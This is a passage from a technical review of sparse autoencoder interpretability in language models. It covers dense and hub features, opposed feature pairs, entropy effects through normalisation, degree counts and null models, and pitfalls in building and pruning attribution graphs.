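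Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features, here 20, to recognise properties such as the sentiment of a review. Bypass changed its accuracy, averaged over four tasks, by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising because the method picks features by how much information they carry about the label, and features that rebuild a nearly constant signal carry very little. Analysts who choose features this way probably don't need to worry much about PC1.

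### Where the effect is weak or absent

The two Gemma models have the lowest PC1 shares of the ten, and their most important features recur more often than the rest when importance is measured by ablation, but not when it is measured by gradients. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, a measure related to attribution patching, 46% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma 2 2B and 16% in Gemma 2 9B, both below the 58% for their whole dictionaries. Bypass raised these figures to 63% and 47%. An analyst who screens features with gradients should therefore check the ranking even in a model where ablation gives reproducible results.

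The choice of ablation matters in other models too. Setting a tile to zero is an extreme change. A milder ablation replaces the tile's activation with another value that the same feature takes when active. With this milder ablation, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any remedy, but only 52% did in Qwen 2.5 7B and 28% in Pythia-1.4B. Zeroing makes the problem worse, but it is not the only cause.

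Results also differ by layer. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recurred in ordinary SAEs, and removing PC1 brought no benefit. The main experiments used passages of at most 128 tokens, so the effect may be weaker in SAEs trained on longer texts.

Total error can also understate content error outside language models. In DINOv2-base, a vision transformer, PC1 holds 96% of the variance in the image patches. SAEs there had a total error of 1.3% and a content error of 34%, about 26 times as large. Removing PC1 reduced the content error only to 33%. In a version of the model with register tokens, extra tokens that take over the role of the outlier patches, PC1 held 4% of the variance and the two errors were nearly equal, at 43% and 44%. The registers brought the total error close to the content error but did not make the reconstruction more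 accurate.

None of the remedies eliminates the ordinary disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. With or without PC1, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred in another run. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the small training sets. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, the amount Delisle and Tan used, and 29% did after 50 million. Hubs are unlikely to explain these low figures, because Ghosh and colleagues removed start tokens and extreme norms before training. More data does not eliminate the disagreement either, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of features unstable after 10 billion tokens.

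An analyst who builds a circuit from one SAE should check it against a second SAE trained with a different seed, even after dealing with PC1. Released suites may not include such an SAE. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weak evidence that their features would reappear with a different seed.

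## Features that are active on many tokens or connect to many others

Features that help reconstruct PC1 can show up in the analysis of almost any prompt. SAEs usually learn other dense features too, some of them active on as many as half of all tokens. Their meaning is rarely obvious from the text that activates them. Dropping them as accidents of SAE training would be a mistake if the model uses what they represent.

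How often a feature is active is different from how many other features it connects to. A feature could be active on every token and affect almost nothing downstream, or be active on one token in ten thousand and affect thousands of other features when it is. For language models, there is much better evidence about how often features are active than about how many connections they have.

### Retraining without the dense directions

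Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training produces dense features regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25, counting from zero) and identified the subspace that its dense features span. They deleted that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned many dense features. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

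No new dense features replaced the old ones after their subspace was deleted. The old ones had to disappear, since no feature can represent a deleted subspace, but if training always produced a fixed number of dense features, new ones could have formed in other directions. Their number also levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training doesn't remove them. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the activations themselves. Some researchers add a penalty to SAE training to suppress them. Judging by this experiment, such an SAE would have to leave part of the activation unexplained or split it among rarer features.

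The experiment does not show that the model uses these directions, because a direction can vary on every token without any later layer using it. Testing whether the model uses them requires interventions.

### Opposed pairs

Most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues score feature $i$ by its best match among all other features $j$:

$$s_i=\max_{j\ne i}\ \cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\,\cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\big).$$

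Two opposed features score 1, the product of −1 and −1. Most features that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the SAEs did not contain any. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and at another layer of Gemma.

The pairs exist because SAE activations cannot be negative. Suppose a quantity $c$ varies along one direction of the residual stream and is spread evenly between −3 and 3. One feature can represent the positive values, but the SAE needs a second feature, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. If one is active when $c > 0.5$ and the other when $c < -0.5$, each is active on 42% of tokens. The two are never active on the same token, unlike the tiles that rebuild PC1, which are active together and partly cancel.

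A circuit diagram would show the two opposed features as separate nodes, although they represent one variable, $c$. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$. To change $c$ from 2 to −2, a patch must change the first feature from 2 to 0 and the second from 0 to 2. Patching either feature alone gives $c=0$ and leaves the neuron at 0, so neither appears to matter, yet patching both raises the neuron to 2. Analysts should therefore patch opposed features together.

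### Six classes

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

| Class | What it tracks | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
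| Context-binding | Which of the current text's topics is active | More than 75% of changes after steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the logits directly | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten weakest output directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character | Last layer |
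| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Predicts the feature's activity with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| PCA | PC1 | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One opposed pair at most layers |

(AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The cutoffs are rough, and a few features meet two of them. Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense features. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. Others may be rotated versions of the model's own dense directions, because when several directions are nearly always active, an SAE can represent any combination of them with equal sparsity.

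Several classes carry information that a model would need at every token. For example, predicting a period requires information about how far into the sentence the current token is. The paragraph features follow real paragraph breaks and don't respond to newlines inserted for formatting. Position features, like a shared BOS token, will often show little effect in activation patching because prompts with the same layout give them nearly the same values.

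In the alphabet class, a feature's density can depend on how broad a category it covers. At the last layer, 114 features promote or suppress tokens that share a first letter, but only 21 of them are dense. The dense features cover a single letter, such as "b", while those that activate less often cover longer beginnings, such as "br".

The proportion of dense features stays steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Dense features in layers 0 to 4 share one subspace, those in layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. A direction that is a hub in the middle of the network is therefore probably not a hub at the end.

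### Changing entropy through RMSNorm

The nullspace class is the clearest case in which dense features affect the output without favouring any particular token. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. Some directions have almost no effect in that multiplication. If $n$ is the part of the final vector in those directions and $r$ is the rest, then, leaving out the learned scales,

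$$\mathrm{logits}\approx\frac{\sqrt d\;W_U\,r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

The vector $n$ appears only in the divisor. Making it longer shrinks every logit by the same factor, which flattens the probabilities and raises their entropy (a measure of how uncertain the prediction is).

For example, suppose $r$ has length 3 and $n$ has length 4, so that the whole vector has length 5, and three possible tokens have logits of 3, 0 and 0. The first token then has a probability of 91%, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. Removing $n$ cuts the length from 5 to 3, which multiplies the logits by 5/3 to give 5, 0 and 0. The first token's probability rises to 99%, and the entropy falls to 0.08 nats. If the analyst removes $n$ but keeps dividing by 5, the logits and the entropy don't change.

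Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ran this comparison on the model. At layer 25, only 0.4% of the SAE's features belong to the nullspace class, but three quarters of these are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense features. They replaced the residual stream's value along a feature's direction with a constant and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions on about 10,000 tokens of web text. Some nullspace features changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen features did, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the direction it shares with its opposite, feature 13748, lowered the entropy, but much less when they froze the RMSNorm divisor. The pair's combined activation also correlates strongly with the entropy.

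The frozen test is good evidence that this direction works mainly through normalisation. The remaining effect probably came from the part of the direction that reaches the logits. Other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy. The paper suggests that some of them might carry the signal for attention sinks, but did not test this.

This pair is a hub by its causal effect on the output, because it changes every logit, and it varies with the input. It can also distort patching results. In the example, removing $n$ raises the first token's lead from 3 points to 5, so an analyst would attribute a two-point effect to $n$. The analyst would find similar effects on any other task where one token has a clear lead. To detect this, the analyst can check whether a patch multiplies all the logit differences by about the same factor, then repeat the patch with the divisor frozen. Attribution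 graphs already freeze the divisor, so they omit this effect.

### Following the current topic

In the middle layers, some opposed pairs stay active over long stretches of text, with one feature taking over from the other when the topic changes. In one text, feature 7541 at layer 12 is active on facts about a casino, while its opposite, feature 2009, is active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features seem to separate passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues propose that such a pair works like a register that marks the current topic, so its meaning is not fixed.

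They tested the idea by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Gemma 2 2B continued the beginning of a text, at least 400 tokens long, three times, once without steering and once steered towards each feature of the pair. To steer, they removed both features' directions at the last token and added the chosen one at twice its strength earlier in that text. A second language model then compared each continuation with passages from the same text that had activated the two features. It picked the feature whose passages the continuation resembled, or answered "unclear".

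When steering changed the verdict, the change was towards the chosen feature in 81.5% of cases for one pair at layer 13 and in 76.5% for one at layer 12. If steering had merely disrupted the text, roughly half of the changes should have gone each way. These directions therefore affect what the model writes about.

The evidence that their meaning depends on the text is weaker. When the judge compared the same continuations with passages from other texts, the rate of "unclear" answers across the eleven best pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. This would happen if the features bind to a topic in each text, but also if a pair had one abstract meaning, such as background information versus current events. A steered continuation about a casino would still share little vocabulary with passages about healthcare, so the judge might not match them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot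 rule out such an abstract meaning.

On either reading, labelling feature 7541 "casino facts" from one prompt will mislead anyone who uses the label on another prompt. Averaging the pair's effect over prompts could also hide that effect, because the same direction would favour one answer on some prompts and the opposite answer on others.

### Defining a feature's degree

The number of connections a feature has is its degree. If $w_{ij}$ is the measured effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the number of outgoing connections is

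$$k_i=\sum_j \mathbf 1\big[\,|w_{ij}|>\tau\,\big].$$

*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on applying methods from network neuroscience to transformers, argues that a model has many possible graphs and that a claim about hubs means little unless researchers specify which one they mean. The nodes might be heads, neurons or features, and the effects between them might come from weights, correlations or interventions. The choice of prompts also matters because a feature that is never active on them has no measured effects. The threshold for counting an effect as an edge determines the number of edges, so the paper recommends comparing models at equal density, meaning the same share of possible edges.

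Whether two features count as connected also depends on whether the average uses signed effects or their absolute values. Suppose a feature raises another's activation by 0.6 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.6 on the next. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging the signed effects gives 0 and no edge, while averaging the absolute values gives 0.6 and an edge.

A further problem with graphs built from co-activation is that dense features automatically become hubs. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) connected Gemma 2 features that were active in the same sentences of a biology textbook. Before building the graph, they removed features for punctuation, formatting and other generic patterns. For each pair of remaining features, they then divided the number of sentences in which both were active by the number in which at least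 one was.

That division makes a large difference. Suppose that in 100 sentences, a dense feature is active in 90 and two rare features are active in 5 each, 4 of which they share. If the dense feature is active in all 5 of one rare feature's sentences, the raw count ranks their connection above the one between the two rare features, 5 to 4. After the division, the connection to the dense feature scores 5/90, or 0.06, and the one between the rare features scores 4/6, or 0.67. This is a sensible correction for a graph of related concepts, but it means we can't infer anything about the model from the absence of dense hubs in the finished graph.

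### Every feature at one layer of a biology model

The most complete degree count so far comes from Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer in which each token is a gene and each input sequence represents a single cell. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* measures how every feature at layers 6, 11 and 17 changes when each of 4,065 SAE features at layer 5 is set to zero in turn. A change counted as an edge if it was more than half a standard deviation, in a consistent direction, across 20 cells. This produced 1,393,850 edges.

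Three later layers had 4,608 features each, for a total of 13,824 possible targets. The median feature had 284 edges, reaching about 2% of these targets, and the largest hub had 2,138 edges, reaching about 15%. Eight features had no edges.

The study's edge counts don't support its description of hubs as bottlenecks through which information must flow. Only 6% to 7% of all edges begin at the 72 features with more than 1,000 edges, although that is several times these features' share of all features. The study also didn't test whether removing these 72 features together does unusual damage.

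Comparing this trace with the earlier one of 30 selected features shows how much the setup affects the count.

| | Selected features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Average edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Average edges per feature and layer | 145 | 114 |

The selected features seem to have five times as many connections, but most of the gap disappears after accounting for the number of layers. The remaining difference may come from the choice of features or the number of cells. Using only 20 cells makes each estimate noisier, which could raise or lower the count because the threshold applies to effect size.

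The number of edges also depends on the distance between layers. Layer 6 received 694,646 edges and layer 17 received only 255,823, so a trace that covered just the next layer would give a higher average per layer.

The researcher had chosen the 30 features partly because they had biological labels, but labels are a poor guide to how many connections a feature has. Eight of the 20 most connected features have no label. That is slightly fewer than expected, since 46% of all the traced features are unlabelled, although the study presents it as a striking excess. An analyst who traced only labelled features would still have missed those eight hubs.

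Edges from different features in Geneformer also overlap. Removing three features with related labels together had an effect on layer 17 that averaged 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects exceeded that sum. The opposite happened with the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing one did almost nothing and removing all six had a large effect. Adding up individual effects would therefore overstate a group's effect in Geneformer and understate it for the "an" neurons.

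### Counts in language models

No one appears to have published a comparable count for every feature in a layer of a language model. The closest evidence comes from the one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. The study scores each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it:

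$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the output probabilities $p$. A weight that raised every logit equally would score zero, because the softmax would cancel its effect.

A second score, helpfulness, is the rise in loss when the weight is removed. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, but most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of all weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. If those weights were spread evenly, each feature would keep about 100 of its 4,096 connections to output tokens at the 90% cutoff and about 560 at the 99% cutoff. There is no natural gap between weights that matter and weights that do not, so any degree count for this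 model depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also start from weights, but in full-sized models: two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They ask how each feature would affect attention in the next layer. If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, normalised as the next layer would normalise it, the score of feature $i$ as a query for feature $j$ as a key is

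$$s_{ij}=\frac{(d_iW_Q)\cdot(d_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}.$$

A softmax over all features simulates attention, as if every feature were a separate token. A feature is called a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Finding key hubs this way requires no text, and interventions support the method. In almost every set of tests, removing a key hub changed the attention its position received far more than removing a matched feature from the same position, typically 9 to 37 times as much.

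However, ten strong connections in one head are enough to make a feature a key hub, so a key hub does not necessarily affect far more components than usual. Liu and Deng report that features generally play such roles in only a few heads. Their results are more useful as a warning that an analyst who keeps only features with readable output tokens will tend to discard the ones that direct attention. Only about a quarter of Gemma features promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "cold" or "trust". In most layers of Gemma and the later layers of Llama, such features had weaker attention scores than the rest. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise particular input tokens had stronger attention scores than the rest.

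Attribution graphs also show a feature's degree, but only for one prompt at a time and after pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. In both cases, a feature can lose connections because its neighbours were pruned.

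Degrees from pruned graphs can still be useful for comparisons within one setup. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used them among the inputs to a classifier that detected faulty reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic problems, the classifier's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that did not use graphs. The classifier also used activation strengths, the number of active features and the model's confidence, so the result doesn't show how much the degrees contributed.

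### Comparing hubs with chance

A skewed degree distribution can be mistaken for evidence of design. The usual safeguard is to compare the real network with a null model, a random network that shares some of its properties and shows what to expect from those properties alone.

The rich-club coefficient is a good example. It measures whether hubs connect to one another, as the share of possible edges that exist among the $N_{>k}$ nodes with degree above $k$:

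$$\phi(k)=\frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)},$$

where $E_{>k}$ is the number of edges among those nodes. In many real networks $\phi$ rises with $k$, and some researchers took this as proof of a core of interconnected hubs. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that it rises in completely random networks too. Nodes with more edges are more likely to share one by chance, and for two nodes of degree $k$ the probability is roughly $k^2/(N\langle k\rangle)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\langle k\rangle$ the average degree.

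In a graph of 1,000 features with an average of 10 edges each, two typical features share an edge by chance with a probability of 100/10,000, or 1%. For two hubs with 40 edges each, the probability is 1,600/10,000, or 16%. An analyst who found edges between 15% of the hub pairs would see a cluster fifteen times as dense as usual, even though the hubs were no more connected than chance predicts.

Colizza and colleagues therefore divide $\phi(k)$ by its value in a randomised copy of the network. To make the copy, they repeatedly pick two edges and swap their endpoints, which changes the connections but keeps every node's degree. A ratio above 1 indicates a rich club. By this test, scientists with many different co-authors form a rich club, but the proteins in yeast do not. Neither does the internet, although earlier work had claimed that it did.

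Even the ratio can mislead, because it is rarely exactly 1 in a small sample. *Statistical significance of rich-club phenomena in complex networks* (2007) argues for calculating how often a randomised network would produce an equally large value.

Swapping edges freely in a transformer would create impossible connections from later layers to earlier ones, so *A Path Already Walked* recommends a null model that preserves the order of the layers and the density of edges between each pair of layers. The paper reports no results of its own, but it proposes testing whether a transformer's hubs form a rich club and whether they are also the components that matter most in separate experiments.

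Geneformer's edge counts cannot show whether its highly connected features form a rich club, meaning that they connect preferentially to one another. Every edge in the exhaustive trace runs from layer 5 to a later layer, so no edges between the 4,065 source features could appear. Edge swapping would not explain the skew in the source features' degrees either, because it leaves each feature's degree unchanged.

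The skew needs a different null model, one in which every possible edge is equally likely. Nearly all features would then have between about 290 and 400 edges. The actual range is 0 to 2,138, so the features do differ. But this is a weak test, because features that are active more often or more strongly will change more when set to zero. A fairer test would compare each hub with features of similar frequency and strength. Without that comparison, the Geneformer hubs could simply be the model's most active features.

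### Where the connections lead

Knowing which features a feature connects to may be more useful than knowing how many. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company describes as preliminary, tested whether downstream connections help to predict the effect of steering. It ranked connections by TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), the version of the co-activation weighting from *Circuit Tracing* that gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active:

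$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from source $s$ to target $t$, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero, which removes much of the interference between unrelated features. The score does not remove dense features. For example, if a source's activation is always 2, the fraction equals 2 for every target, so the source keeps all its connections in proportion to their weights.

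In the post's main example, two features both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. Their connections explain the difference. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green", and the second leads to features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

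To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
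|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Without the downstream features, the model did only slightly better than guessing. Adding them to the other two descriptions improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). Moving up one place in a group of five changes the score by 0.25, so the gain is about a third of a place. The test had only ten groups, so the gain could easily be larger or smaller in a bigger test.

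The rankings were based on which downstream features a feature connects to, not how many, so the result does not suggest that high-degree features are better for steering. The colour-naming feature matters to the question about grass because one of its connections leads to the word "green", and it would matter just as much without its other connections.

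## Building attribution graphs without losing what hubs do

To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the analyst replaces each MLP with transcoder features, freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, computes the edges, and prunes the nodes and edges with little influence. Freezing hides much of what a hub does, and pruning can leave the graph full of hubs that have little to do with the prompt.

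### Replacing the MLPs

When transcoders replace all of a model's MLPs, their errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model made the same top prediction as the original on only half of the test prompts. Adding error nodes for a given prompt makes the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so an analyst can't trace what produced them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method across several organisations, report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

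Massive activations make large transcoder errors likely. The largest one in Llama 2 7B is 2,622, so a transcoder that reproduced it to within 1% could still leave an error of 26, about 130 times the median activation. An error node of that size could appear at the first token of every prompt.

Current tools avoid this by leaving out the first position. Decode Research maintains circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building these graphs. According to its release notes, it puts a special token in front of each prompt, excludes that token from attribution to avoid artifacts, and sets the token's error nodes to zero. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, it zeroes the error nodes at the first four positions. Those positions hold the same tokens in every prompt, and the transcoders were not trained on them. An earlier version zeroed only the first of the four, so its graphs may contain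 spurious error nodes. For GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues put an end-of-text token in front of each prompt and excluded it because the first token's large norm distorted their scores. Adding the token did not affect the model's loss.

Leaving a sink's contribution out of the graph is a sensible default for a no-op sink, which adds almost nothing to other tokens, but it is riskier for a broadcast sink. Suppose a feature's total input is 3, of which 2 comes from a vector that a head broadcasts from the first token. If the graph leaves out that contribution, its edges account for only 1. The missing part also varies with how much attention the head gives the first token, so it isn't necessarily a constant bias. The analyst can check for missing contributions by comparing the sum of a feature's incoming edges with its actual input.

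Excluding fixed positions also does not remove hubs at other positions, such as the first period in Llama 2 7B. The usual measure of a graph's quality is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* defines as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. Excluding positions affects this score, so two graphs' scores are comparable only if both graphs treat the first position in the same way.

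### Freezing attention and normalisation

Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}\big)^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}.$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$ is the direction feature $t$ responds to. $J$ adds up all the paths between them through attention heads and the residual stream. Each step through a head multiplies the signal by the head's attention weight on this prompt. The graph therefore shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

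One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes happy visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off right after a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". Suppose a head at the last token has an attention score of 8 for "Sally" and 6 for a no-op sink, ignoring all other tokens. "Sally" then gets 88% of the attention. Suppose also that one feature contributes 6 of the 8 points. Without it, the score for "Sally" would be 2, and its share of the attention would be 2%. If full attention to "Sally" adds 10 to the "Sally" logit, removing the feature lowers the logit by 8.6. The graph leaves out the feature's effect on attention, however, because the attention weight is fixed at 0.88 even if the feature is changed or removed.

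Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem on the same prompt. Their graph had strong edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit, which showed only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. The graph for a multiple-choice question likewise linked the token "B" to the answer "B" without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

The usual validation experiments also miss the effect of a feature that works by moving attention off a sink. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature to test a graph, they keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values, so such a feature still appears to do nothing. Comparing the result with a second run in which attention is free to change would reveal the feature's effect.

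Freezing the normalisation divisor hides other effects, including those of the dense features that change the entropy of the prediction. With the divisor frozen, removing a massive activation from the graph also leaves the other channels as small as before, whereas in the model they would grow. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the frozen replacement predicts the internal effects of small changes. One layer after the change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could become very inaccurate. They suspect the missing normalisation is the reason. An edge is therefore better evidence of which features affect each other than of how strongly they do so.

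### Pruning by influence

Pruning starts by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $\bar A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B=\bar A+\bar A^2+\bar A^3+\cdots=(I-\bar A)^{-1}-I.$$

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep those at the top until they account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the node threshold has these effects:

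| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

A hub can rank highly by contributing a little to many features. Suppose 100 features each supply 1% of the input to an output node, and a hub supplies 5% of the input to each of those features. The hub's total influence on the output is then 5%. A feature that supplies half the input to two of the 100 has an influence of 1%, though it may be the one specific to the prompt.

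Absolute values create a further problem when hubs cancel. Suppose an output receives +10 from hub A, −9 from hub B and +2 from feature C, and the contributions from A and B don't change between prompts. Together, the hubs add a constant 1, so only C explains how this prompt differs from others. By absolute value, however, A, B and C account for 48%, 43% and 10% of the influence. At the default threshold, pruning keeps only A, because adding B would bring the total to 91%. The graph therefore attributes the output to a constant and omits C, the feature the analyst is looking for.

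Tracing the difference between two logits, which Circuit-tracer supports, partly solves the problem because a hub that raises both equally has no direct edge to that difference. Another option, which Ameisen and colleagues raise, is to build graphs for a family of similar prompts and leave out the features that appear in all of them. That could remove a feature that is always active but varies in strength, so the analyst should compare activation values as well as lists of active features.

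Pruning also makes a graph look much sparser than it was. The default settings cut the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, so the average number of connections per node falls by about 98%.

### Features that share a cutoff

An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt. In SAEs and transcoders that use TopK, an intervention can easily change which features are active. Only the $k$ highest-scoring features stay active, so all features share a cutoff, the $k$th-highest score.

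Suppose $k=2$ and four features have scores of 5, 4, 3.9 and 1, so the first two are active. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.2, to 4.1, the third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 4.1 and the second feature's drops from 4 to 0, even though the second feature's score hasn't changed. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the scores of all the others. A standard attribution graph would predict no change, because the only score that changed belongs to a feature that was inactive.

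Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens, using pairs of SAEs on adjacent layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one active feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

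Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the point at which it would enter or leave the selection its margin. The proposed margin graph uses the same derivatives as the standard graph but applies them to every feature, active or not, and then selects the top $k$ again. If $p$ holds the original scores, $z$ the original activations and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted change in scores, the two predictions are

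$$\hat z^{\mathrm{standard}}=z+P\,\widehat{\Delta p},\qquad \hat z^{\mathrm{margin}}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(p+\widehat{\Delta p}\big),$$

where $P$ sets the entries of the originally inactive features to zero. The margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true change in activations, so predicting no change would score 1.

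| SAE pair | Standard, feature set to zero | Margin, feature set to zero | Standard, feature reduced by a tenth | Margin, feature reduced by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Li's own SAEs for Pythia-70M | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ReLU SAEs for a variant of Pythia-70M | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

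The ReLU row shows that the main problem is the jump at the cutoff. Zeroing a feature also turned some ReLU feature on or off in 69% of cases, but these switches made up only 5% of the squared change because a ReLU feature grows smoothly from zero.

The improvement comes from selecting features again. When Li included the inactive features but kept the old cutoff, the error on the first pair, pooled over three intervention strengths, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. The margin graph's advantage disappears for large interventions. Zeroing all 16 active features of the first pair at once gave errors of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the standard one.

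Although the margin graph predicted activations more accurately than the standard graph, it was worse at predicting what the model would do. On subject–verb agreement, Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the verb preference with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, which would have given an error of 0.237.

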